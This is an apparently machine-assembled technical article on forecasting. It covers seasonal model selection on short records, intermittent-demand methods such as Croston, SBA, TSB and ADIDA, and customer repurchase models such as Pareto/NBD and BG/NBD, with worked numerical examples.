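| 4 years | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
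| 8 years | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With eight years of data, both criteria are close to the break-even point. With two years, AIC accepts patterns that are too weak, while AICc rejects patterns up to ten times stronger than the break-even point. This is partly because AICc scores the whole predicted distribution, not just the central forecast. A model that fits twelve averages to 24 months greatly underestimates the noise, and AICc penalizes that as well. AICc protects well against false seasonality, but on a short record it can also remove a strong and useful seasonal pattern.

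### Fewer candidate models

An information criterion penalizes the parameters in each model, but does not account for the number of models the software tries. Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured how much that search increased error on simulated series with 24 observations and no seasonal pattern. They used ARIMA models, which forecast from a series' own recent values and recent forecast errors. AutoARIMA, which had to choose how many of these terms to include, had errors 9.9% to 13.9% higher than a version that was given the right number and only estimated their coefficients.

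*Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) tested smaller sets of candidate models on 50,045 real monthly series. For each series, the researchers used AICc to choose a model and forecast 18 months ahead. They measured accuracy by MASE, the average absolute forecast error divided by the in-sample error of a seasonal naive forecast. Choosing among all 19 usable exponential smoothing models gave a MASE of 1.046, and choosing among a selected eight lowered it to 0.942.

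Most of that improvement came from removing the four models that let a trend grow by a constant percentage, which can produce explosive forecasts. Removing them lowered the error to 0.947, and cutting the remaining 15 models to eight lowered it by only another 0.5%.

The ARIMA results are better evidence of how the number of candidate models affects accuracy. Petropoulos and colleagues raised the maximum number of lagged terms from one to eight, which increased the number of candidates from 5 to 495. The error fell from 0.962 with 5 candidates to 0.931 with 70 (up to four terms), then rose to 0.941 with all 495. The full set had about 1% more error than the set of 70 and took about 60 times as long to run.

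The retail test used 28,298 series of daily sales of individual products at Walmart stores. Petropoulos and colleagues forecast 28 days at a time, 13 times, and refitted the models each time. Because the series contain zeros, they could use only six exponential smoothing models, four of which were in the reduced set. They measured error with RMSSE, the square root of the average squared error, scaled by the in-sample error of a naive forecast. The reduced set had an error of 0.714, compared with 0.713 for the full set, and needed 31% less computing time. An ensemble of decision-tree models, based on the winning entry in a forecasting competition that used the same data, scored 0.717.

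This result gives a retailer good reason to use the smaller set, which is almost as accurate. But it is weak evidence about overfitted seasonal patterns, because the two models that Petropoulos and colleagues removed had undamped trends, and half of the models in each set were seasonal.

### When the model leaves out a strong season

Removing detail from a model can harm its forecasts as much as adding detail. Ebrahim and El-Kotory's comparison of TimesFM-3 with classical methods shows this clearly, because they generated the data and knew the true process behind every series. They simulated 200 series from each of nine processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200 series. The processes included steady autoregressive series, a sudden change of level, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand. Every method forecast the next 12 observations,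 and the researchers fixed the protocol before producing any forecasts.

Two of the processes produced monthly data with a yearly cycle. One was a seasonal ARIMA process, in which each value depends partly on the value a year earlier, and the other followed an exponential smoothing model. The classical methods received the correct period of 12 months, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values.

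With two complete cycles of the exponential smoothing data, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. Automatic exponential smoothing had the correct model among its candidates but did not choose a seasonal form for any of these series. On the seasonal ARIMA data, it chose a seasonal form for 8.5% of the series, and AutoARIMA never did. AutoARIMA's error was 2.28, compared with 1.32 for TimesFM-3. The researchers repeated the test with a second software package and found the same failures.

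The AICc penalty is large enough to explain why exponential smoothing dropped the seasonal component. With 24 observations, the simplest seasonal smoothing model has 15 parameters and the simplest non-seasonal one has three. AICc selects the seasonal model only if it reduces the in-sample squared error by a factor of about 31. Such a large reduction is difficult even when the season is strong, because the in-sample error measures forecasts one month ahead. A non-seasonal model can follow a smooth yearly wave from month to month, and the monthly changes have only about a quarter of the wave's variance. The same model misses almost all of the wave when it forecasts the next 12 months.

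The ranking changed once the series contained at least four cycles. AutoARIMA's error was then 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA data and 4% to 12% lower on the exponential smoothing data. Adding the month of the year as an input to TimesFM-3 did not eliminate this difference, and it raised TimesFM-3's error in seven of the eight combinations of seasonal process and length.

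More history helps only if the model can handle changes in the pattern. The seasonal pattern in the ARIMA data drifted, and the Theta method removes one fixed seasonal pattern before forecasting. Its error rose from 1.94 with 48 months of data to 4.16 with 200. Fourier terms usually have the same limitation. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* describes seasonality as usually "remarkably constant" and says a fixed pattern is a problem mainly for long series. When a record covers several years, it is worth checking whether the recent cycles still look like the early ones.

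### Matching the detail to the strength of the season

The two simulations seem to support opposite advice because their seasons differ greatly in strength. In Kolassa's series, the pattern variance is 0.033 times the noise variance. In the two seasonal processes of Ebrahim and El-Kotory, the cycle starts as a wave of height 10, with a variance of 50, and the random shocks have a variance of 4, so the ratio is 12.5, nearly 400 times higher. The comparison is rough, because those shocks also change later values, but the difference is far too large for that to matter. With two cycles, the break-even ratio is 0.46, which puts Kolassa's season well below the strength worth fitting and the other two well above it. The seasonal naive forecast would do badly on Kolassa's data, but it was the best method on Ebrahim and El-Kotory's.

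Many real series fall between these extremes. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and gave each method only the last 24 months. The seasonal naive forecast was the least accurate, with a MASE of 1.31, compared with 1.18 for AutoARIMA, 1.13 for automatic exponential smoothing and 1.05 for TimesFM-3. Most of the series had strong trends, which the seasonal naive forecast does not model, so its higher error is not evidence that the seasons were weak. The results do show that the large failures in the simulation are not typical of monthly data. With the full histories, a median of 281 months, AutoARIMA's error fell to 0.94 and TimesFM-3's to 0.93.

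When a record has only two cycles and the strength of the season is uncertain, a forecaster can halve the fitted seasonal swings, which is the same as averaging the flat and seasonal forecasts. For a stable pattern with independent noise, the halved version beats both of those forecasts whenever the pattern variance is between about 0.15 and 1.4 times the noise variance. If there is no season, it adds about 11% of the noise variance to the expected squared error, compared with 46% for the full pattern. Above that range, the full pattern is the better choice, even if the software automatically selects a non-seasonal model.

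## Forecasting series that are mostly zeros

Forecasters call demand intermittent when it is zero in many periods and positive at irregular times. Spare parts, slow-selling products and infrequent customers all produce demand like this. Even a 100-week record may contain too few purchases to reveal a pattern. If 90 of the weeks are empty, the accuracy of any forecast depends mainly on the other ten.

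### What to count before fitting a model

The most important number is the count of events, meaning periods with any demand. Two other measures describe how far apart the events are and how much they vary in size:

average demand interval (ADI) = number of periods ÷ number of periods with demand

squared coefficient of variation (CV²) = variance of the non-zero demand sizes ÷ (their mean)².

A product with monthly demand of 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 has three events in twelve months, so its ADI is 4. The sizes 3, 5 and 2 have a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 2.33, which gives a CV² of 0.21.

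Rožanec and Mladenić (2021), in *Reframing demand forecasting*, describe an influential classification that Syntetos, Boylan and Croston published in 2005. It uses cut-offs of 1.32 for ADI and 0.49 for CV²:

| | CV² below 0.49 | CV² above 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| ADI below 1.32 | Smooth | Erratic |
| ADI above 1.32 | Intermittent | Lumpy |

An ADI of 1.32 means that demand occurs in about three-quarters of periods. The example product falls in the intermittent class, a term used more narrowly here than usual, but three orders are too few to classify it with confidence. One more order, for 12 units, would raise its CV² to 0.67 and move it into the lumpy class. The classification also depends on the length of the periods. A customer who orders about every ten days has an ADI of 10 in daily data and close to 1 in monthly data.

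Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025) point out in *Why do zeroes happen?* that the cut-offs came from comparing the theoretical squared errors of two forecasting methods, Croston's and a corrected version of it. Many companies now sort their products into the four classes and then use other methods, for which the cut-offs have no particular meaning.

### Zeros that do not mean zero demand

A zero in a sales record may mean that nobody wanted the product, or that the shelf was empty, the shop was closed or the recording system failed. A model fitted to zeros from stock-outs will forecast stock-outs instead of demand.

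False zeros can outnumber real ones. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, found that 79% of the zeros in a public dataset of Wikipedia page views were missing values that someone had replaced with zeros. Filling the gaps in a sales record can also create zeros for periods before a product launched or a customer signed up.

Svetunkov and Sroginis propose a classification that removes suspicious zeros before sorting the series:

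1. List the intervals between successive demands and smooth them to estimate the probability of demand, which may change over time.
2. Flag any interval that is too long to be plausible at that probability, and remove it as a likely stock-out. In their retail study, the threshold was the longest 0.1% of intervals expected by chance.
3. If no zeros remain, classify the demand as regular. Otherwise, fit several models and use AIC to decide whether the zeros are just the low end of the range of sizes ("smooth intermittent") or need a model of their own ("lumpy intermittent").

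Each of these three types can come in whole units or fractions, which makes six classes.

The second step works only when demand is frequent. If demand occurs independently with probability p in each period, the chance of k empty periods in a row after a sale is (1 − p)ᵏ. At the 0.1% threshold, a run of empty weeks becomes suspicious after five weeks for a product that sells in 80% of weeks, and after ten for one that sells in half of all weeks. For a product that sells in 10% of weeks, it takes 66 weeks, so a stock-out would have to last 15 months to look suspicious.

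In simulations, Svetunkov and Sroginis's method for detecting stock-outs became less accurate as demand became rarer. They hid five stock-outs of five periods each in series of 100 observations. The AUC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.98 when demand occurred in 90% of periods, 0.75 at 30% and 0.47 at 10%. Forecasters therefore need stock records for very sparse series, because sales alone cannot show whether a zero means no demand or no stock.

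### How little a few events reveal

If orders arrive independently at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count of n orders then has a standard error of about √n, so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√n. That is 50% for four orders and 10% for 100. A longer record reduces this error only if it contains more orders.

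Splitting the orders among seven weekdays makes each estimate much less accurate:

| Orders in the record | Error of the overall rate | Average orders per weekday | Error of each weekday's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.6 | 132% |
| 25 | 20% | 3.6 | 53% |
| 100 | 10% | 14.3 | 26% |
| 700 | 4% | 100 | 10% |

If a user has placed only four orders, at least three days of the week have none, so a model that estimates each day separately forecasts zero demand on those days. Even with 100 orders placed at a constant rate, the busiest day of the week will typically have about twice as many orders as the quietest.

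Real demand is often more variable than the Poisson distribution allows. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), a paper on airline bookings, recommends starting with the simplest count model and adding detail only when diagnostics show a need for it. One diagnostic is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, which should be close to 1 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. For the example product it is 3.2, because each order contains several units. The number of orders may still follow a Poisson distribution even though the number of units does not. The standard error of total demand is then about the square root of the sum of the squared order sizes, √(9 + 25 + 4) = 6.2 units. Average demand is 0.83 units a month, with a standard error of 0.51.

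### Croston's method step by step

Exponential smoothing works poorly on such a series because it treats the zeros like any other value. Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2020), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, explain the flaw that Croston identified in 1972: the forecast is highest just after a purchase and lowest just before the next one. Croston's solution was to smooth the demand sizes and the intervals between demands separately, and to update both only when demand occurs:

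new smoothed size = α × latest size + (1 − α) × previous smoothed size

new smoothed interval = α × latest interval + (1 − α) × previous smoothed interval

forecast per period = smoothed size ÷ smoothed interval.

The smoothing constant α sets the weight of the latest observation. With α = 0.1, and starting from the first size and interval, the example works out as follows:

| Month of demand | Size | Interval | Smoothed size | Smoothed interval | Forecast per month |
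|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 3.08 | 2.99 | 1.03 |

Croston's forecast of 1.03 units a month is higher than the historical mean of 0.83 because the three empty months at the end lower the mean but leave the forecast unchanged. Up to the last order, the mean was 1.11, which is above the forecast. If the product never sells again, the forecast will stay at 1.03.

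### The bias and its correction

Croston's method also has a small upward bias, because dividing by an uncertain interval gives too high a rate on average. Suppose the estimated interval is equally likely to be two or four months. The average interval is three months, which corresponds to 0.333 orders a month, but the average of the two estimated rates, 1/2 and 1/4, is 0.375.

For demand that occurs independently with a constant probability, the bias as a fraction of the true rate is approximately

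α/(2 − α) × (1 − 1/ADI).

With α = 0.1, this upward bias is never more than 5.3%. The Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) corrects it by multiplying Croston's forecast by 1 − α/2. In the example, this factor is 0.95 and lowers the forecast from 1.03 to 0.98.

The correction works best when demand is rare. The bias then approaches its maximum, which the correction would cancel exactly, because (1 − α/2) × [1 + α/(2 − α)] = 1. When demand occurs in almost every period, there is little bias to remove, and SBA's forecast is nearly 5% too low. This is consistent with the 2005 classification, which recommends Croston's original method for smooth series and SBA for the other three classes.

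### Forecasts that fall during a silence

SBA still ignores the empty months after the last order. The TSB method, which Teunter, Syntetos and Babai published in 2011, smooths the probability of demand instead of the interval and updates it in every period:

after an empty period: new probability = (1 − β) × old probability

after a period with demand: new probability = β + (1 − β) × old probability.

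The forecast is this probability times the smoothed size, and the smoothed size changes only when demand occurs. With both smoothing constants at 0.1 and a starting probability of one-third in month 3, the example forecast is 1.10 after the order in month 9. Each empty month then lowers it by 10%, so it is 0.80 by month 12. After another year without orders, it would be 0.23. TSB therefore suits products that may be going out of use, but it also lowers the forecast during gaps that arise by chance.

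ADIDA, the aggregate–disaggregate intermittent demand approach, removes zeros by grouping periods into blocks. It adds up the demand in each block, forecasts the total for the next block and divides that forecast by the number of periods in the block. In blocks of four months, the example series becomes 3, 5, 2. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.1 gives a forecast of 3.08 per block, or 0.77 a month. The forecast depends on the block length, and blocks of three months give 3, 0, 7, 0 and a forecast of 0.94 a month. A related method, IMAPA, averages the forecasts from several block lengths.

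The methods' forecasts for the example range from 0.77 to 1.03 units a month. The historical mean has a standard error of 0.51, so twelve months of data is not enough to tell which forecast is best.

### How the methods compare

If demand is stable, the historical mean should be hard to beat. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.1 is then only as accurate as an average of about 19 observations, even when many more are available. Türkmen and colleagues note that using exponential smoothing contradicts Croston's simplest model, in which demand sizes and the intervals between demands each come from one unchanging distribution, so plain averages of past sizes and intervals are enough.

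Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated demand that occurred at random in 30% of periods, with an average size of five units. Across the four series lengths, the RMSSE was 0.692 to 0.744 for the historical mean, 0.694 to 0.763 for SBA, 0.700 to 0.753 for ADIDA and 0.716 to 0.764 for TSB. Demand that is independent over time is the most favourable case for the historical mean, so using the other methods is justified only when demand really changes.

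Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, looked for such an advantage in real data. They compared eleven methods that forecast a full range of possible demand, several of them based on Croston's separation of occurrence and size. They used each method to forecast from two successive dates, for horizons of 6 to 28 periods. The simplest method uses the past values as the forecast distribution, so its average forecast is the historical mean. The table compares this method with TWEES, a new method that smooths both average demand and the probability of demand.

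| Data | Length of each series | Zeros | RMSSE, historical mean | RMSSE, TWEES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 car parts | 24 months | 22% | 0.838 | 0.839 |
| 118 pasta products | 1,798 days | 24% | 0.740 | 0.731 |
| 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts | 84 months | 90% | 0.703 | 0.702 |
| 280 Walmart products | 1,913 days | 51% | 0.899 | 0.830 |

TWEES gained almost nothing on the air force parts, which average about eight events each, but its error was 8% lower on the Walmart products, which have hundreds. TWEES does not model weekday patterns, so this advantage probably comes from following changes in the level of demand over five years.

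Past values are less reliable for forecasting unusually high demand. For the car parts, Damato and colleagues fitted the models to only 12 or 18 months of data, and a forecast taken directly from those values can never exceed the largest of them. At the 99.5% level, a quantity that demand should exceed only once in 200 months, that forecast had an error score of 0.100. Fitting a standard distribution to the same values lowered the score to 0.052. A company that sets safety stock from a short record should therefore use a fitted distribution, even if the historical mean is good enough for forecasting average demand.

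*Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (Kislinskii and Hameed, 2026) found that two more flexible models, CatBoost and XGBoost, did badly on the same air force data. Both use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Their inputs included the month, quarter and year as well as recent demand. When tested on the last 3, 6 or 12 months of each series, they had an RMSSE of 0.704 to 1.268, compared with 0.456 to 0.626 for SBA, TSB, ADIDA, IMAPA and ordinary exponential smoothing.

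The ranking was different for mean absolute error. CatBoost was the best single model at 3 and 12 months and almost level with TSB at 6, while SBA was the worst at every horizon. Absolute error favours forecasts near zero when most periods have no demand, so this result is weak evidence that CatBoost predicted demand well.

Kislinskii and Hameed also combined the two approaches, using CatBoost to predict whether demand would occur and IMAPA to predict its size. This lowered IMAPA's RMSSE by 9.7% at 3 months, 3.0% at 6 and 1.3% at 12. But rounding IMAPA's forecasts to whole numbers, which turns forecasts below half a unit into zero, lowered the error more. At 3 months, IMAPA's RMSSE was 0.462 before rounding and 0.399 after, compared with 0.417 for the unrounded combination. When both were rounded, the combination's RMSSE was lower than IMAPA's by 5.8%, 2.1% and 1.0% at the three horizons.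 Some of the combination's original improvement therefore came from forecasting zero more often.

The study did not include the historical mean, which was within 0.2% of the best method on these parts in the *fable.intermittent* benchmark. Both studies rely on the same 5,000 parts. Chin and colleagues point out that public benchmarks contain little spare-parts data with many zeros and that companies rarely publish their own, so there is little other evidence to check these results against.

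### When calendar features help

Calendar features, such as the weekday or month, let a model forecast different demand at different points in a cycle. Kislinskii and Hameed did not test their boosted trees without these features, so the poor results could have other causes. Still, monthly features are probably of little use for a single air force part. Even with a strong monthly pattern, where the standard deviation of the monthly rates is half their average, the break-even rule for independent orders requires 44 events, which would take about 37 years at one event every ten months.

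Schoess and von Wangenheim measured how well simple patterns predict when demand will occur. For each series, they ranked the next 64 days or hours by the chance of activity. They used separate validation data to choose the best simple ranking, usually one based on average activity by weekday or hour. They then scored that ranking on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Empty periods | Score of the best simple ranking |
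|---|---|---|
| Individual Amazon customers, daily | 87.5% | 0.008 |
| Wikipedia pages, daily | 65.6% | 0.015 |
| Walmart products, daily | 64.1% | 0.043 |
| Favorita grocery items by store, daily | 45.7% | 0.103 |
| New York taxi pickups by location, hourly | 73.7% | 0.185 |

The share of zeros does not determine whether a calendar pattern is useful. Taxi pickups have more empty periods than the Walmart products but a much higher score, probably because many passengers share the same daily routine. For the Amazon customers, a weekday pattern was the best simple choice in only three of five data splits. In the other two, ranking earlier days above later ones worked better. None of the more elaborate methods, including twelve foundation models, scored above 0.014 on these customers.

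A model trained on many series can use features that a single series has too little data to support. On the Favorita items, a boosted-tree model trained on the histories of many items scored about 0.196, nearly twice the score of the best simple ranking. In tests on more than 40,000 series, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Intermittent time series forecasting* that a small neural network trained on many series forecast more accurately than models fitted to each series separately.

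Calendar features can make even a pooled model less accurate. Svetunkov and Sroginis used a pooled regression to forecast two weeks of sales for about 31,000 products. They found that the retailer's indicators for promotions, holidays and special events made the forecasts less accurate, so they dropped them. Forecasting separately whether a product would sell and how much helped much more, and reduced the average RMSSE of their boosted-tree model from 0.92 to 0.66.

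When a calendar-based model scores very high, the test itself needs checking. Rožanec and Mladenić trained a pooled model, with weekday features among its inputs, to predict the days on which a car-parts manufacturer would make shipments for each of 516 product-customer pairs. Shipments in each series were about two months apart on average. The model reached an AUC of 0.97 at horizons of both 14 and 56 days, while the older methods scored between 0.50 and 0.54. A nearly fixed shipping schedule could explain this result, but so could leakage of information from the test period into the model.

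For a single infrequent user, calendar features make sense when they need very few parameters, such as one rate for weekends and one for working days, or when they encode a known fact. If a shop is closed on Sundays, the Sunday forecast should be zero, and the model needs no data to estimate it.

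## Predicting when an infrequent customer will buy again

The simplest way to forecast a customer's next purchase is to average the gaps between past purchases and add the result to the date of the last one. A customer who bought on days 0, 18 and 40 has gaps of 18 and 22 days, so this repurchase-cycle rule forecasts the next purchase on day 60. Repeating the 20-day interval gives purchases on days 80, 100 and so on, and counting these dates forecasts the number of purchases in any later period. The rule adapts to each customer by fitting a separate parameter, the average gap, but an infrequent customer may have only one or two gaps from which to estimate it.

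### Random buyers who look regular

If a customer buys at random at a constant average rate, the gaps between purchases follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The first of two gaps, divided by their sum, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The longer gap is at most 1.25 times the shorter one when this fraction is between 4/9 and 5/9, which has a probability of one-ninth.

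The two gaps of a random buyer are therefore within 25% of each other 11% of the time, so among 10,000 random buyers with three purchases each, about 1,110 will appear to have a regular cycle. The next gap will fall within 25% of the average of the first two for only 13% of them. The figure is the same for the other 8,890 customers, because the length of a random buyer's next gap doesn't depend on how similar the first two were.

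When a forecast is the average of two random gaps between purchases, its expected squared error is three times as large on the next gap as on the two gaps used to compute it. Three gaps are much less likely than two to look regular by chance. Only 1.1% of random buyers have all three gaps within 25% of each other.

### Missing customers and unfinished gaps

Forecasters often apply the rule only to customers with several purchases, because the others have too few gaps to average. This selects customers who happened to buy often while they were being observed. Suppose every customer buys at random, once every 13 weeks on average, and a company follows each of them for 39 weeks after their first purchase. About 58% will make at least three more purchases, and their observed gaps will average only 8 weeks. Applying the rule to these customers overestimates how often they will buy by over 60%.

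Requiring a minimum number of purchases can also hide a real pattern. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying What Helps Customer-Return Timing*, studied customers of Thumbtack, a US marketplace for home services, who had made at least three paid requests. They acknowledge that this filter excludes any seasonal effect on whether new customers join or return for the first time.

The rule also leaves out the unfinished gap since the last purchase. Long gaps are more likely than short ones to be unfinished when the data end, so an average of completed gaps is usually too short. If a customer's completed gaps average 5 weeks and the customer has not bought anything for 20 weeks, the rule puts the next purchase 15 weeks ago.

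Dividing the time since the first purchase by the number of repeat purchases gives an average gap that includes the time since the last purchase. This works for someone who buys at random times and is still a customer. But a long time without a purchase may also mean that the customer has left for good, which an average gap cannot represent.

### Random purchases and silent dropout

A shop, unlike a subscription service, usually receives no notice when a customer leaves. Buy-till-you-die models deal with this by estimating how often customers buy and how likely they are to have left. Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo published the best-known one, the Pareto/NBD model, in 1987. Fader, Hardie and Lee (2003), in *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way*, set out its five assumptions:

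1. While active, a customer buys at random at a personal rate, λ.
2. The purchase rates vary across customers according to a gamma distribution, with parameters r and α.
3. A customer may drop out at any moment, at a personal dropout rate, μ. The company does not observe this.
4. The dropout rates follow another gamma distribution, with parameters s and β.
5. A customer's purchase rate and dropout rate are independent.

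Fader and colleagues proposed the BG/NBD model as a simpler alternative that runs in a spreadsheet. It keeps the same assumptions about purchases but allows customers to leave only immediately after a repeat purchase. The probability of leaving, p, follows a beta distribution across customers, with parameters a and b.

With this change, the model implies that a customer who has never made a repeat purchase cannot have left, however long the silence. It also implies that frequent buyers leave sooner, because they get more opportunities to leave. Ghosh and Schein (2026), in *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models*, note that real customers often behave differently.

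Each model has four parameters for the whole customer base, whereas the repurchase-cycle rule has one for each repeat customer. To forecast for an individual, the models also use that person's number of repeat purchases (frequency, x), the time from their first purchase to their last (recency, tₓ), and the time from their first purchase to the end of the data (T). The dates of the purchases in between don't affect the forecast, because the models assume that purchases are random. The forecast combines the individual's record with the pattern across all customers, which is a form of shrinkage.

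### The chance that a customer is still active

In the BG/NBD model, the probability that a customer with at least one repeat purchase is still active is

P(active) = 1 ÷ {1 + [a/(b + x − 1)] × [(α + T)/(α + tₓ)]ʳ⁺ˣ}.

The term after "1 +" compares the possibility that the customer left after the last purchase with the possibility that the customer stayed and has not happened to buy since. As time passes without a purchase, T grows while tₓ stays the same, so it becomes more likely that the customer has left. The exponent r + x makes this happen faster for frequent buyers.

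*Customer Base Analysis with BTYDplus* (Platzer, 2021) shows the effect with the Pareto/NBD model, fitted to one year of purchases by 1,525 customers of an online grocery shop. The table covers hypothetical customers who made one to five repeat purchases in their first 12 weeks and then nothing for the next 40. The last column comes from a model that treats purchases as random in the same way but assumes customers never drop out.

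| Repeat purchases | Chance of still being active | Forecast for the next year | Forecast without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9% | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.11 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.05 | 4.9 |

The customer with the most purchases has the lowest forecast. Forty weeks without a purchase is plausible for an active customer who buys a few times a year, but not for one who bought five times in 12 weeks. The model without dropout ranks these customers in the opposite order.

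Leaving out dropout also made the forecast of total demand much too high. The real customers made 3,389 purchases in the following year. The model without dropout forecast 6,355, which is 87.5% too many, while Pareto/NBD forecast 3,991, still 18% too many.

### The CDNOW test

Fader and colleagues tested both dropout models on customers of CDNOW, an online music shop. They fitted the models to 39 weeks of data on 2,357 people who had first bought in early 1997, then forecast the next 39 weeks. BG/NBD under-forecast total repeat purchases by 4% and Pareto/NBD by 2%.

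In the first 39 weeks, 1,411 customers made no repeat purchase. They have no gap between purchases to average, and a forecast based on each customer's own average number of repeat purchases would be zero. Yet they made 334 purchases in the later period, 18% of the total. BG/NBD forecast 0.23 purchases per customer in this group, close to the actual 0.24, while Pareto/NBD forecast 0.14.

The models can forecast for these customers because they estimate how purchase rates vary across all customers. For CDNOW, the BG/NBD estimates were r = 0.243 and α = 4.414. With these values, a customer with no repeat purchase in 38.86 weeks has an expected rate of r/(α + T) = 0.0056 purchases a week, or about 0.22 purchases over the next 39 weeks, before allowing for dropout.

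BG/NBD assumes that all 1,411 customers were still active, but its accurate forecast does not show that they were. Fewer active customers buying more often could have produced the same total.

BG/NBD can be less accurate when purchases are rare. Fader and colleagues generated data from 81 versions of the Pareto/NBD model and used BG/NBD to forecast sales in a later year. The average error was 2.7%, and the largest was 7.0%. In the ten versions with the largest errors, an average of 19% of customers bought anything, compared with 45% in the others. Since the simulated customers followed Pareto/NBD's assumptions, this test shows how closely BG/NBD matches that model, not how well either model describes real customers.

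Pareto/NBD did much worse in a later test on CDNOW data. Xie (2019), in *Neural Network Based Parameter Estimation Method for the Pareto/NBD Model*, applied it to 9,428 customers and forecast 4,105 purchases when they made 7,634, a shortfall of 46%. Rounding may explain part of the shortfall. Xie reports whole-number forecasts, with 7,479 customers at zero, and rounding an expected 0.14 or 0.23 purchases down to zero would remove most of the demand from infrequent customers. Adding up the fractional forecasts before rounding the total avoids this loss.

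### One customer worked through

Customer 0006 in the CDNOW data made seven repeat purchases, the last of them 29.43 weeks after the first purchase. The average completed gap is 29.43/7 = 4.20 weeks, so the repurchase-cycle rule forecasts 39/4.20 = 9.3 purchases in the next 39 weeks. But when the data end, at 38.86 weeks, the customer has not bought anything for 9.43 weeks, more than twice the average gap.

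With the fitted values a = 0.793 and b = 2.426, the BG/NBD probability is

P(active) = 1 ÷ [1 + (0.793/8.426) × (43.274/33.844)⁷·²⁴³] = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.094 × 5.93) = 0.64.

The expected number of purchases is 3.3, about a third of the rule's forecast. Applying the model's adjustments one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Adjustment | Forecast for the next 39 weeks |
|---|---|
| None: average the completed gaps | 9.3 |
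| Include the silence since the last purchase | 7.0 |
| Combine the customer's rate with the pattern across all customers | 6.5 |
| Allow for dropout during the next 39 weeks | 5.2 |
| Allow for the 36% chance that the customer has already left | 3.3 |

The two dropout adjustments account for just over half of the reduction, and the unfinished gap accounts for most of the rest. Recency has a strong effect. If the seventh repeat purchase had come in week 20, the chance that the customer was still active would be 14%.

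The 64% also depends on how the model represents dropout. With Fader and colleagues' estimates for Pareto/NBD, the same customer has a 75% chance of still being active and an expected 3.7 purchases. The models' forecasts of total sales differed by only two percentage points, but their estimates of the chance that this customer is still active differ by 11 points.

*New Perspectives on Customer “Death” Using a Generalization of the Pareto/NBD Model* (Jerath, Fader and Hardie, 2011) examined this problem with a third model, PDO. In PDO, each customer has a chance to leave at regular intervals, regardless of when they buy. A three-week interval fitted the CDNOW data best. Compared with Pareto/NBD, PDO estimated that the average customer bought less often but stayed longer.

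Jerath and colleagues found that models can differ dramatically in their estimates of customer dropout. The evidence for including dropout in a model is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of modeling it. On the CDNOW data, the two extra parameters in Pareto/NBD raised the log-likelihood by 169 over a model without dropout, when a gain of 3 would have been significant at the 5% level. A company never observes the moment of dropout, so it should treat dropout probabilities as estimates that depend on the model, and test them by comparing the purchases they imply with actual purchases.

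### Evidence for real personal cycles

Some customers do buy on a schedule, but the models described so far cannot use that information. A common remedy is to replace the exponential distribution of gaps between purchases with a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter k. Purchases are random when k = 1 and become more regular as k rises. The standard deviation of the gaps is the mean divided by √k, so at k = 4 it is half the mean.

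Two gaps per customer are enough to estimate a k that all customers share, provided there are many customers. For each customer, the analyst divides one of the last two gaps by their sum and calls the result M. Then

k = [1 − 4 × variance of M] ÷ [8 × variance of M].

For random buyers, M has a variance of 1/12, which gives k = 1. Platzer found k = 1.8 for the grocery customers, which indicates mild regularity.

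Even at k = 2, two similar gaps between purchases are not enough to identify a regular customer. At this level, 17% of customers have two gaps within 25% of each other, compared with 11% of random buyers. Data from thousands of customers can reveal regularity in a group, but the difference is too small to tell which customers are regular.

Platzer also estimated k separately for each grocery customer with at least ten purchases, and the median was 3.3. Frequent buyers may be more regular, but estimates of k from about ten gaps also tend to be too high. A company that measured regularity only in its most active customers could therefore easily overestimate it in the rest.

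Lee and colleagues used a different measure for other kinds of demand. They calculated how much of the variation in the logarithm of a gap the previous gap explains:

| Data | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 1.4% |
| Thumbtack home-service requests | 2.2% |
| Taobao shopping actions | 3.4% |
| RetailRocket web browsing | 6.3% |

These shares would be much higher if customers had strong cycles of different lengths. They are not directly comparable with k, because they would also be near zero if all customers shared one regular cycle. Only the Thumbtack data record paid requests, so the other datasets are indirect evidence about purchases.

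Lee and colleagues treat these figures as the upper limit on how well anyone could predict the next gap, but a longer history may do better, because one previous gap is a noisy measure of a customer's usual gap. If gaps vary independently around a stable average for each customer, knowing that average exactly would explain a share of the variation equal to the square root of each figure, or only 12% to 25%.

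### What regularity adds to a forecast

The Pareto/GGG model extends Pareto/NBD by giving each customer their own k. According to *Ticking Away the Moments*, which introduced it, even mild regularity can improve forecasts for individual customers, and the improvement grows as purchases become more regular. The model needs only one summary of each customer's history beyond recency and frequency.

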